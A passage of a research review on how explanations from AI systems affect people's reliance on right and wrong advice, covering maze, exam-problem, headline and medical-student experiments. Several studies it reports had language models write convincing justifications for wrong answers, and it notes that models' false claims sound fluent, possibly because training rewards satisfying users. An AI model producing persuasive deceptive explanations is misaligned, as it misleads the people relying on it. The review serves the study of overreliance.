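Boxes helped physicians use good advice, but neither type of explanation protected them from bad advice. The small difference in the bottom row could easily be due to chance, and with only two wrong recommendations per physician, the trial may have been too small to detect a real one. Physicians who saw boxes also agreed with the advice more quickly, whether it was right or wrong. The trial had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either type was better or worse than none. Difficult cases may also partly explain the low scores in the bottom row.

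### When checking costs less than doing the task

Vasconcelos and colleagues don't think these failures are inevitable. They argue that a person who receives advice can either accept it, which takes almost no effort, or engage with the problem by solving it alone or checking the AI's answer. An explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes engaging noticeably easier. Highlighting a short review can't reduce overreliance much, because reading the highlights carefully is nearly as much work as reading the review.

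In one experiment, people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the exit, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong. Following a highlighted path is much easier than solving a large maze, so explanations should help more as the maze gets bigger.

The results mostly agreed with this prediction. Explanations reduced overreliance in large mazes (50 by 50 squares) but made no difference in small ones (10 by 10). The researchers had also expected a reduction in medium-sized mazes but didn't find one. In a second study, they replaced the highlighted path with a list of directions, such as "left, left, up", which contained the same information but was harder to check. People who saw the list accepted wrong answers more often than people who saw the path, and did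 no better than people who saw no explanation.

Vasconcelos and colleagues then made the errors as obvious as they could by changing the colour of the path from the point where it crossed a wall. Overreliance was zero in this group, which had only 15 people. In another study, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they could earn 50 cents for each large maze than when each maze was worth one cent.

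These are the clearest results in favour of explanations, but a path through a maze is an unusual explanation because it proves the answer. If the path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the exit is correct. A feature attribution can't prove that a prediction is correct. A faithful chart helps the loan officer check the model's reasoning, which is useful if the flaw is there, but it doesn't make the prediction itself easier to check. For stroke risk or tomorrow's weather, no explanation available at the time can show for certain whether the answer is right.

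The account also doesn't fully explain the apartment experiments. The flaw there was easy to find, since people only had to look at one figure and the number of bedrooms. But they first had to realize there was something to check, and the clear model seems to have made that less likely.

### Making people think before they accept the advice

Buçinca and Malaya tried to force people to engage with the problem. Their method, which they call cognitive forcing, changes the order or timing of the advice so that it is harder to accept quickly. For example, a system can make the user wait before it shows an explanation. The delay gives the user time to form an opinion, which they might never do if the advice were there from the beginning. If the advice then conflicts with that opinion, the user has a reason to look more closely.

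According to Vasconcelos and colleagues' summary of the results, cognitive forcing reduced overreliance but also made people less willing to accept correct advice. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which is a practical problem for anyone selling such a system.

The third apartment experiment gives some independent support. Its 1,000 participants estimated the price of all twelve apartments before they knew that there would be a model. They then saw the model's predictions and could revise their estimates. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured how far people moved with a standard formula:

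weight of advice = distance from first to final estimate ÷ distance from first estimate to the model's prediction

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. This measure did not differ significantly between people who saw the clear model with two inputs and those who saw the black box with eight. People who could see inside the model were also no longer worse at correcting its errors on the unusual apartments. Perhaps they had already noticed the extra bathrooms while making their first estimate, before they saw the model's prediction. The evidence comes from comparing separate experiments, though, and the third also differed from the first in other ways, such as having a shorter training phase.

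Thinking first does not protect people who have nothing to base an opinion on. Sadeghi's participants also gave their own answer before they saw any advice, and explanations still made them more likely to abandon it. Few people can tell from a list of chemical measurements whether water is safe, whereas almost anyone can see that three bathrooms are too many for one bedroom.

### Whether accepting wrong advice was a mistake

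An experiment may count someone as over-reliant even though they made the best decision available to them. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, a person working alone is right 60% of the time, and nothing on the screen distinguishes good advice from bad. The person does best by accepting all the advice, which makes them right 80% of the time, but their over-reliance is then 100% because they also accept every wrong answer.

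*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) argues that researchers can call participants' decisions biased only if participants had enough information for a perfectly rational person to work out the best response. Participants need to know what they can choose, how the researchers will score each choice, and how the information on the screen relates to the outcome, for instance how often a prediction like this one is right. The researchers should then compare participants' choices with the best response, not simply with what happened. Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast gives a high chance of rain hasn't made a mistake if the day stays dry.

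Hullman and colleagues examined 46 recent studies of decisions made with AI. In 39 of them, the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of those 39 studies (26%) had at least one condition in which participants received enough information to justify such a conclusion.

This objection applies to some of the experiments above more than others. Bansal's participants knew what each correct answer was worth, saw the AI's confidence and found out after every review whether they had been right, so they could learn when to follow the AI. In the first apartment experiment, participants practised on ten apartments and saw their real prices, but were paid a flat fee. None of the ten had an unusual layout, so practice could only have taught them that the model was reliable. Sadeghi's participants entered a draw for gift cards that didn't depend on their accuracy, so some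 may have wanted to finish quickly rather than to be right.

The objection weakens claims about how much people should have relied on the advice more than it weakens comparisons between groups. If an explanation contains no information about whether the advice is right, the best response to the advice is the same with or without it. If people who see such an explanation accept more advice than people who don't, the explanation has changed their behaviour without giving them a good reason. But they may have had no way of knowing that it was uninformative, and real explanations are rarely this uninformative.

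### Why average accuracy can hide the harm

Bansal and colleagues collected earlier experiments in which explanations had appeared to improve decisions. Where there were figures, the results had a common pattern.

| Task | People alone | People with AI and explanations | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51% correct | 75% correct | 87% correct |
| Predicting someone's income bracket | 65% correct | 73% correct | 75% correct |
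| Judging the nutrition of meals | 46% correct | 74% correct | 75% correct |
| Estimating apartment prices | $331,000 average error | $232,000 average error | $200,000 average error |

People did better with the AI than without it, but the AI did best on its own. Such results can't show that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad, because people would also have improved by accepting more of the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong.

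The size of this effect depends on how accurate the AI is. For a question with two possible answers:

change in accuracy = (share of advice that is right × rise in acceptance of right advice) − (share that is wrong × rise in acceptance of wrong advice)

If an explanation makes people accept 10 percentage points more of all advice, and the AI is right 95% of the time, their accuracy rises by 9.5 − 0.5 = 9 points, even though they catch fewer of its mistakes. With Bansal's AI, which was right 84% of the time, accuracy would rise by 6.8 points. The actual change on the beer reviews was close to zero, which requires acceptance of wrong advice to rise about five times as much as acceptance of right advice. This may be because people were already accepting most of the right advice and had little room to accept more.

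## Experiments with written explanations from language models

The chart of the refused loan showed factors on both sides, but a written explanation from a language model usually supports one answer. For one experimental group, Palod and colleagues gave a model a science problem and a proposed answer, and told it to explain why the answer was correct, even when the answer was wrong.

People who defend a wrong answer often hesitate or contradict themselves, which can warn a listener. Language models give fewer such signs. Palod and colleagues note that the models' false statements often sound as fluent as their true ones. They suspect that training contributes to this, because developers train models to produce text that satisfies users, and an explanation can satisfy users without being correct.

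Text also has an advantage over a chart, because it can contain steps a reader can check, such as a line of algebra. It might therefore help people who can follow the steps and mislead people who can't.

### Hard science problems

Palod and colleagues wanted participants who could follow an explanation but couldn't solve the problem themselves, so they recruited high-school graduates online and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Each person saw eight problems with an AI's answers, four right and four wrong, and judged whether each answer was correct. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers chose the rest at random. Participants received $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgment.

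The answers came from R1, a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek that shows its full reasoning trace. There were five groups of 25 people, and what they saw with the answer differed:

- One group saw nothing but the answer.
- Another saw R1's reasoning trace.
- A third saw a summary of the trace in under 250 words, which OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had written.
- A fourth saw a one-sided justification, in which another DeepSeek model, V3, explained why the answer was correct.
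- The last group saw V3's reasons why the answer might be correct and why it might be incorrect.

The main results were as follows.

| Shown with the answer | Answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 43.6% |
| One-sided justification | 66.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 40.9% |

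Palod and colleagues write in their introduction that traces and one-sided justifications significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but in their figures false trust was highest among people who saw only the answer. In a footnote, they attribute this to those participants' limited knowledge, but they recruited the other groups in the same way.

False trust is also the wrong measure for the claim in their abstract, which is that traces and justifications make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are correct. To test that, we need the share of wrong answers that people accepted. Half of all the answers were wrong, so it follows from the table:

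wrong answers accepted = answers accepted × false trust ÷ 0.5

For people who saw traces, this is 64.5% × 41.9% ÷ 0.5, or about 54%. The paper later reports nearly identical figures, along with the share of correct answers that people accepted.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
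| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| One-sided justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Another set of figures in the paper gives slightly different rates of accepting wrong answers, about 53% for the answer alone and 55% for the trace. On either set, the abstract's claim of an indiscriminate rise in acceptance doesn't hold for traces, because people who saw a trace accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers and hardly any more of the wrong ones. The one-sided justification fits the claim better, but it still raised acceptance by 14 points for right answers and only 4 for wrong ones.

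Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against an answer improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But people who saw traces judged just as many answers correctly. The summaries also made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, though the effects were smaller.

These differences are all based on about 100 wrong answers per group, and the paper reports no significance tests for them. A rough calculation that treats every judgment as independent gives the following intervals for each difference from showing the answer alone.

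| Shown with the answer | Change in wrong answers accepted | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | 0 points | −14 to +14 |
| One-sided justification | +4 points | −10 to +18 |
| Arguments for and against | −7 points | −21 to +7 |

The true intervals are probably wider, because some people accept nearly everything and others very little. So traces might make people accept considerably more wrong answers or considerably fewer, and the results don't show which. By the same method, the increase in right answers accepted with traces is between about 2 and 28 points. This is one of the clearest differences in the experiment, and it favours showing the trace.

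The better evidence for persuasion comes from asking participants after each problem whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. When people said a trace had helped, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they said it hadn't, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. A trace that seems clear may stop people from looking for mistakes. But people could also have decided first that an answer was right and then called its trace helpful.

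Most answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, so an unhelpful trace was a useful warning. This may be why people did fairly well with traces, which can be long and untidy and may show where the model had difficulty. A summary can remove these signs. When people found a summary unhelpful, they accepted even fewer answers (25%) but judged only 58% correctly.

### Arguments for and against

Asking a model to argue both sides is a simple remedy that a company could add to an existing product. Palod and colleagues compare it to asking the reviewers of a research paper for its strengths and weaknesses before someone else decides whether to accept it. Compared with the one-sided justification, the arguments for and against lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 11 percentage points and of right answers by 6. People who saw both sides accepted 57.3% of the answers, the same share as people who saw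 the answer alone, so the arguments didn't make people more suspicious overall.

It is less clear why the remedy would work, though it probably depends on how good the critic is at finding errors. In one example in the paper, the AI had correctly solved an integral. V3's case for the answer went through the calculation. In its case against the answer, V3 listed mistakes that someone might make, such as getting −1 instead of 1 at one step, but found none in the solution. If the answer had been wrong, V3 might have pointed to a real error, and a reader could perhaps have distinguished that from a list of possible mistakes. But if V3 had missed the error, the reader would have had two fluent arguments and no way to choose between them.

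It may also depend on the reader. Before they saw the AI's answer, participants said whether they could solve the problem.

| Could you solve it? | Correct judgments, answer alone | Correct judgments, arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| I know the answer | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| I might, given time | 47.4% | 64.0% |
| No | 46.7% | 56.7% |

The top row suggests that arguments against a right answer can lead knowledgeable people to abandon it. But few people claimed to know the answers, and 61.5% could be as few as 8 out of 13 judgments. The middle row is more promising.

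Earlier, similar attempts give less reason for optimism. Highlighting the evidence for both labels on the beer reviews didn't make people more accurate. Palod and colleagues also cite Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), who tested several ways to improve people's reliance on language models. The methods reduced overreliance but didn't improve appropriate reliance, presumably because people rejected good advice along with the bad. Arguments for and against may avoid this problem, but showing that would take a much larger experiment.

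### False headlines with reasons attached

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a false answer misleads people more when it comes with a false explanation. Each of the 589 American participants rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then labelled each headline true or false, sometimes wrongly, and participants could change their ratings. Some participants saw only the labels, while others also saw explanations.

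OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote the explanations by completing the sentence "This is false because" or "This is true because", so it could produce one for either side of any headline. The researchers then picked explanations that stayed close to the headline and checked the facts and logic of each one.

| | Belief in false headlines | Belief in true headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a wrong label | +0.71 | −1.72 |
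| Further effect of an explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The explanations made people's beliefs less accurate for both kinds of headline, but the label caused most of the total loss in accuracy, and the explanation only about 30%. Participants learned only at the end that some of the feedback was deceptive, so they had no particular reason to doubt a system that appeared to be checking facts.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, which is the finding in their title. They hadn't planned this comparison, and the rating scale may explain some of the difference. Someone who gives a true headline 4 out of 5 can move up only one point after an honest explanation but down three after a deceptive one. Deceptive explanations would then look more persuasive even if both kinds were equally convincing.

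People did notice some bad arguments. An explanation is logically invalid if its claims could all be true while the label is false. People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the deceptive explanation was invalid than when it was valid, about as much as the average explanation had added. For true headlines, the difference wasn't significant. So unlike the people at Langer's photocopier, these participants didn't accept just any reason, at least when the headline was false.

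People who said they knew more about a topic were more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation. Danry and colleagues suggest that these people overestimated their ability to judge. But participants rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, so a deceptive explanation may have made some of them feel more knowledgeable.

Two other experiments also suggest that wrong explanations can be hard to recognize. According to Palod and colleagues, a study by Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers to general knowledge questions. Palod's own data don't show this pattern for traces. The type of question may matter, because an explanation of a general knowledge answer often just adds facts the reader doesn't know, whereas a physics solution has steps to follow. Kim's participants relied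 less on incorrect answers when they saw sources or when the explanation was inconsistent.

Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) studied trust instead of reliance. According to Palod and colleagues, participants who saw each response in isolation rated those with unfaithful explanations as trustworthy as those with genuine ones. People normally use chatbots this way, seeing one answer with no second explanation to compare it with.

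### Medical students who couldn't answer the questions

A trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* found a much larger effect than any of these. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 111 medical students into three groups of 37. The students had finished their foundational courses but hadn't started their main clinical training. They answered 25 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam with no explanation, a correct AI-generated explanation or a misleading one. The researchers deliberately made the latter misleading, often by drawing a false conclusion from accurate premises.

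Solan (2026), in a news report on the trial, gives the results.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 3) | Wrong answers that matched the option the misleading explanation promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 1.42 | 25% |
| Correct | 23% | 1.90 | 30% |
| Misleading | 9% | 1.92 | 70% |

Both kinds of explanation raised confidence by about half a point, and students were more confident even when they answered wrongly. Students who saw correct explanations were more confident about the questions they got right than about those they got wrong, while students who saw misleading explanations were about equally confident in both cases.

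Teng and colleagues conclude that false explanations do more harm than correct ones do good. The harm is clear, but it is strange that correct explanations showed no benefit. In the misleading group, 91% of answers were wrong and 70% of those wrong answers matched the option the explanation promoted, so students chose that option about 64% of the time. If correct explanations had been equally persuasive, students who saw them should have chosen the right answer about as often. They did so only 23% of the time, which is about what guessing would achieve on questions with four or five options.

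The medical quality of the correct explanations is not an obvious reason for this, because an editorial on the trial, *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, describes them as rigorously verified. They may have set out the relevant facts without pointing as clearly to one option. If so, the false and correct explanations differed in how clearly they favored an answer, as well as in accuracy. The journal released the article before final editing, with a warning that it could contain errors.

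The effect varied by question. For the most persuasive misleading explanations, 82% of students picked the promoted wrong answer, compared with 18% of students who saw no explanation. For less persuasive ones, the figures were 42% and 23%. According to Solan, the researchers caution that the harm may be smaller in practice because they used only fully correct and fully incorrect explanations.

### Proposals that no one can mark right or wrong

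*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) examines a kind of decision that has no answer to look up. In the experiment, 228 people screened 48 early-stage innovations. According to Harvard, the innovations were entries to a 2024 global health competition run with MIT Solve, and 72 of the evaluators were experts and 156 were not. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4, and some saw the same recommendations with a written explanation.

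The explanations made people follow the AI more often but didn't improve their decisions. It is less certain whether people who saw explanations did better than people who had no AI. Lane and colleagues (2025) reported that both groups with AI made better decisions than the group without it. In a 2026 version of the research, quoted in Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), only the recommendations without explanations improved decisions.

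The extra compliance came mainly from recommendations to reject. Wright reports that people who saw explanations turned down more proposals that an independent panel of experts would have advanced. The researchers think these people were "substituting persuasive text for independent verification." The panel's opinion is only a stand-in for the truth, since no one yet knows which of the innovations would have succeeded. Still, wrong rejections are worrying because the organization never sees what the proposal would have become and so can't learn from the mistake.

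*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account of the experiment, separates subjective criteria from objective ones. On subjective criteria, people followed explained recommendations 12 percentage points more often than unexplained ones. On objective criteria, which people could check against the proposal, those who engaged more deeply with the AI overrode it more often. This is similar to the finding with mazes, where an explanation helped people only if it made the answer easier to check.

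*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports another large experiment, in which adding written explanations to AI predictions made people rely on the predictions somewhat more often but made no substantial difference to the accuracy of their decisions. This was true however persuasive the explanations were, though there was some early evidence that the most persuasive ones made decisions worse.

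### Do the results apply to newer models?

Most of the models in these experiments are old. Danry and colleagues used GPT-3 because it was the most advanced model available when they ran their study, and GPT-4, R1 and GPT-4o-mini have since had successors. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so these percentages are unlikely to apply to them. Palod and colleagues made half of the answers wrong because people who accept everything from a nearly perfect system will almost always be right. Someone who uses a much better model for exam problems has good reason to accept more than 57% of its answers.

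Readers will probably still struggle to spot errors as models improve, because a better model doesn't make them better at physics or medicine, and its remaining mistakes will tend to be on the questions they find hardest to check. Danry and colleagues expect newer models to produce more convincing arguments for their mistakes, which is plausible, though their experiment can't show it. Teng's result depends less on the age of the model, since the researchers themselves wrote the errors into the explanations.

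The results for traces are harder to apply to commercial products, because their users rarely see a full trace. The summary condition in Palod's experiment is more relevant to these users, and it had only a small effect in either direction.

In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT study of skin disease published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, primary care physicians and members of the public saw medical images along with an AI's prediction. Depending on the experimental condition, they were also shown similar images, another form of explanation or no explanation.

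Written explanations from a language model had the largest effect on laypeople. According to a researcher quoted in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, they improved accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. If both figures are percentage points, the explained advice would raise average accuracy if the AI was right more than about 62% of the time. Many systems can reach that rate, so looking only at the average could again obscure the harm in cases where the AI is wrong.

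### When text helped people

The physicians in the skin disease study kept their accuracy when the AI gave them bad advice with a convincing explanation. Columbia DBMI reports that this resistance grew with clinical experience, and that medical knowledge without much practice gave less protection. The explanations were also least useful to the physicians, who did best when they saw only the prediction, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*.

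HospiMedica also reports that people relied on the AI more when they saw explanations before forming their own opinion, and that they often found vague or generic reasons more convincing. A vague reason is harder to contradict because it doesn't include specific details that could turn out to be wrong, such as a border that a mole doesn't have.

Some novices benefit from a language model's help. In a randomized trial, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students who used a model diagnosed rheumatic diseases more accurately than students without one, and more accurately than the model alone. To outperform the model, the students must have rejected some of its wrong answers or combined its suggestions with their own knowledge. The trial didn't separate the effect of the model's explanations from the effect of its answers, but it shows that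 novices can still think for themselves when using a fluent system.

Text also helped when it described what was wrong with an answer. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) studied systems that find documents and then write an answer from them. They showed people two answers to the same question, one made worse by giving the system poor documents or none. People said which answer they trusted more, then chose again after seeing an explanation of each. For a weak answer, they might read in the explanation that the answer had no traceable source or covered only one aspect of the topic.

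People trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with them. In 69 cases, they switched from the worse answer to the better one. Links between individual statements and their sources caused the most switches, and notes about missing topics the fewest. Only 21 people took part, and six of them did more than half of the comparisons, so the result could depend heavily on a few careful readers. Even with explanations, people did not prefer the better answer in 45% of comparisons, and some preferred the worse one because it was clearer or gave more practical advice.

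These explanations were unusual because they were all true. Łajewska and Balog had made some of the answers weak themselves, so they knew which ones were weak and why. A system in ordinary use would have to detect a weakness before it could warn users about it.

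## What readers believe an explanation has told them

Most of the experiments so far recorded what people did after seeing an explanation. They show that people often fail to notice when an explanation is wrong, but they show less about why. People may miss these errors because they take more from an explanation than it contains. Researchers have looked for this by testing people's comprehension and asking them to think aloud.

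### Experts who misread their own tools

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied how data scientists use two popular tools for explaining models. Data scientists build models for a living, so they might be expected to misread such explanations less often than other people. One tool was SHAP, which produces charts like the loan officer's. The other was a generalized additive model, or GAM, which calculates a separate contribution from each input and adds them up, so its charts show the model itself rather than an approximation of it.

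The researchers interviewed six people about problems that often come up in their work, watched eleven data scientists use the tools to look for such problems, and then surveyed 197 data scientists. According to a summary by Jude (2020), the data scientists tended to over-trust the tools. Few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

Many of these participants trusted the charts more than their understanding justified, even though they knew a lot about models. The lawyers and doctors in earlier experiments knew their subject but not the model.

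### A test of what an explanation leaves out

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) distinguished between knowing what an explanation shows and knowing what it leaves out, both of which a reader needs. They tested 200 people in the United Kingdom, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. The setting was a health app that predicts whether someone has a high risk of a chronic disease.

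The researchers used only simple models whose workings they could inspect, so every explanation was faithful. Each participant saw four types:

- Feature importance was a bar chart of how much the model relies on each input overall. Unlike a feature attribution, it is about the whole model and not one prediction.
- A decision surface was a map of how one person's prediction would change if two inputs changed and the others stayed the same.
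- A counterfactual was a sentence telling someone, for instance, that the model would have put them at low risk if their glucose had been 150 and their BMI 29.
- Model architecture was the model itself, either as a tree diagram or as an equation with a table of its weights.

Participants saw two statements with each explanation and marked each one as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them, though the other sounded relevant too. For example, participants couldn't tell from the bar chart whether a higher BMI and insulin level would raise the predicted risk, because the bars showed how much these inputs mattered but not whether they raised or lowered the risk.

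| Explanation | Correct about what it showed | Correct about what it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Model architecture | 50% | about 27% |

Figures marked "about" are estimates calculated from the regression results that Xuan and colleagues report. Guessing among three answers would be right 33% of the time, so people did worse than chance on questions about what three of the four explanations left out.

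This is partly because they rarely chose the third answer, "cannot infer". It was correct for four of the eight statements, but people chose it less than twice on average. By the estimates above, they chose it for about 28% of the statements where it was right and 19% of those where it was wrong, which suggests they could hardly tell the two kinds apart. The format of the test may have made this worse. People who are asked whether a statement is true tend to assume there is an answer, and someone reading the same chart at home might never have thought about the direction of the bars.

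Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. For statements about what the explanation showed, their confidence averaged 72 and they were right 64% of the time. For statements about what it left out, their confidence averaged 67, but they were right only about 28% of the time.

Xuan and colleagues also compared the confidence of people who were right with that of people who were wrong. For all four explanations, people who correctly understood the information shown were more confident than those who didn't. When asked about information the explanation left out, people who invented an answer were more confident than those who saw that there was none. This difference was significant only for feature importance and model architecture, and some of it is to be expected, since a person with no idea would choose "cannot infer".

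The study's title refers to its boldest claim, that the explanations people understand best are also the most misleading. The evidence for this claim is weaker. On questions about information the explanations left out, only the counterfactual differed significantly from model architecture, while feature importance and the decision surface did not. The fairest comparison is between the counterfactual and the decision surface, because people who saw explanations of the decision tree judged the same statement about both, that BMI and glucose were the most influential factors. More people recognized that they couldn't tell whether this was true from the counterfactual than from the decision surface.

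People also found counterfactuals harder to understand than the two charts, and complained more about a lack of detail in counterfactuals than in any other type of explanation. Perhaps an explanation that feels incomplete makes readers more careful not to read too much into it. But understanding an explanation well doesn't seem to make people careless. Participants who scored higher on what the explanations showed did no worse on what the explanations left out, and more educated participants did better on both.

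Xuan and colleagues doubt that adding a note about what each explanation leaves out would be enough, because there are too many things to list and readers may not know how to apply the warning. They would rather combine explanations, so that a counterfactual about BMI and glucose comes with a chart of which inputs matter most, but they haven't tested this. Intervals on the bars would not solve the problem either, because an interval shows how exact a bar is, and these readers misunderstood what the bar measured.

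### Feeling that one understands

Psychologists had found a similar overconfidence long before anyone tested it on machine explanations. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices, such as zippers and flush toilets. The participants then wrote out, step by step, how some of the devices work, and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell because writing the explanations revealed gaps they hadn't known about. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

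People's ratings of their own knowledge fell less, or not at all, when they had to recall facts, describe a procedure or retell the plot of a film, so the exercise doesn't simply make everyone more modest. One reason Rozenblit and Keil gave for the larger drop with devices is that people can work out a good deal about a device while looking at it, and mistake this for knowledge they hold in memory.

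A loan officer who has seen charts explaining twenty refused loans may feel that she knows how the bank's model works. But each chart explained only one applicant's score, and she inferred the general rule herself. If asked to predict the score of a new applicant, she might not know whether a low balance always counts for 15 points, or only when income is also low.

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Michael Chromik and colleagues asked people with no technical background to explore SHAP-based explanations of a model's individual predictions in a spreadsheet-like interface. Forty people took part in moderated sessions and 107 online. Participants rated how well they understood the model, and their ratings fell when the researchers then examined that understanding. According to Xuan and colleagues, participants had drawn conclusions about the whole model from explanations of single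 cases.

A falling rating shows that people had overestimated their understanding, and it also suggests a quick remedy. Asking a user to predict the model's next output takes a minute or two and would expose some of the gaps. The effect may not last, since the officer will read another finished explanation with the next file.

Reasoning traces invite a similar mistake, because they read like a story in which each step leads to the next. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), Mosh Levy and colleagues tested whether people can tell which steps influenced later ones. They measured how later steps changed when an earlier one was different, then gave readers multiple-choice questions about which steps had an influence. Readers were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on questions where most readers agreed, the majority was right only 42% of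 the time, so readers often chose the same wrong answer.

Traces can still help someone check an answer. In Palod's experiment with exam problems, people who saw traces accepted more of the right answers and hardly any more of the wrong ones. A reader can find an error in a line of algebra without knowing whether the model depended on that line. The danger is greater for an auditor who reads a trace to learn whether the model used an applicant's age, because the auditor needs the trace to be a true account of how the model reached its decision.

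### Weighing an explanation against one's own judgment

A reader who misunderstands the model might still reject a bad explanation because it conflicts with what she knows about the world. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. Their 26 participants judged either whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, based on a census profile, or which of five professions a person had, based on a short biography. They first judged 16 cases alone. Then they judged the same cases with an AI's predictions and explanations, thinking aloud as they decided. The AI was wrong in six cases.

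For half of the cases the explanation was a feature attribution, shown as bars for the census profiles and as coloured highlights for the biographies. For the other half it was a pair of examples, the two most similar people in the model's training data. Participants could see the AI's prediction and the correct answer for each.

The explanation made little difference to people who were sure of their own opinion, whether they were right or wrong. One participant who knew something about truck drivers' pay said, "I'm actually going to ignore the AI prediction." When people held a strong opinion that agreed with the prediction, they decided quickly, sometimes without looking at the explanation.

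People with weak opinions read the explanations most closely. They looked for a sign that the AI had made a mistake, and if they found none, or couldn't make sense of the explanation, they tended to accept the prediction. One participant spent a long time on the bars for an unfamiliar occupation, remarked that the result "doesn't seem unbelievable to me", and went with the AI. The best account of why readers accept wrong explanations is probably that those who most need an explanation are the least able to find fault with it, and they treat finding no fault as a reason to agree.

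Some participants first checked the bars against their own ideas of what affects income, then revised those ideas to fit the explanation. This is a sensible way to learn if the model is good, but if it is bad, they have given up their only means of noticing.

The layout mattered too. In the biographies, the highlights lay on top of the text, and one participant complained that they made people "think less" even when the highlighted words were uninformative. Another skimmed the coloured words but would otherwise have read more. Chen and colleagues noticed that people more often admitted having a weak opinion when they saw feature attributions. With examples, they could look at the case before consulting the similar people.

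This may partly explain why the two types of explanation had different effects. With feature attributions, participants were no more accurate than they had been alone, and they relied too much on wrong predictions. With examples, they relied less on wrong predictions and did better than they or the AI had done alone.

Similar pictures had the opposite effect in the bee experiment, but the AI had classified all of those pictures the same way, so they could only support its answer. Chen's examples came with the correct answers, so participants could see when the AI had been wrong about someone similar. Participants couldn't have improved just by copying those answers, which would have been right only 60% to 63% of the time on the data held back for testing.

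Chen and colleagues call their figures exploratory, and participants made only 78 decisions about wrong predictions with each type of explanation. Most participants had experience with machine learning, and 42% considered themselves experts. Having to talk may have made them think harder than they would at work. The recordings are therefore better evidence of how people reason about explanations than of how often people make mistakes.

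### How often people question a chatbot

Users outside the laboratory aren't asked to rate explanations or think aloud, so Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, looked at what people wrote after a language model answered them. They used about 98,000 English-language conversations from two public collections, one of chats users had shared and one of chats users had agreed to have recorded. The collections cover ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity up to 2025.

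A language model sorted the users' replies. A reply counted as checking if the user asked for a source, for the grounds of a claim or for confirmation, as in "Are you sure?" It counted as challenging if the user disputed the answer or offered a correction, and as accepting if the user carried on. Of about 369,000 replies to a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% were checking or challenging.

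Much of this questioning came from a few conversations. Among conversations with at least five such replies, users in the most sceptical tenth questioned the model in about 71% or more of their replies. Conversations that began with a technical problem or a request for information were more than twice as likely to fall into this group as those that began with a writing task. Users who ask for help with code can run it and see it fail, which may be why they object more often.

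The answers often sounded better supported than they were. About 32% referred to research, experts, reports or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The first figure is probably too high, because a person who reviewed about 20 of the flagged answers agreed that only two-thirds of them referred to an authority. Even so, at least ten answers appealed to an authority for every one that included a link. Users may have seen links that are missing from the records, because ChatGPT and Gemini conversations were saved without their source panels.

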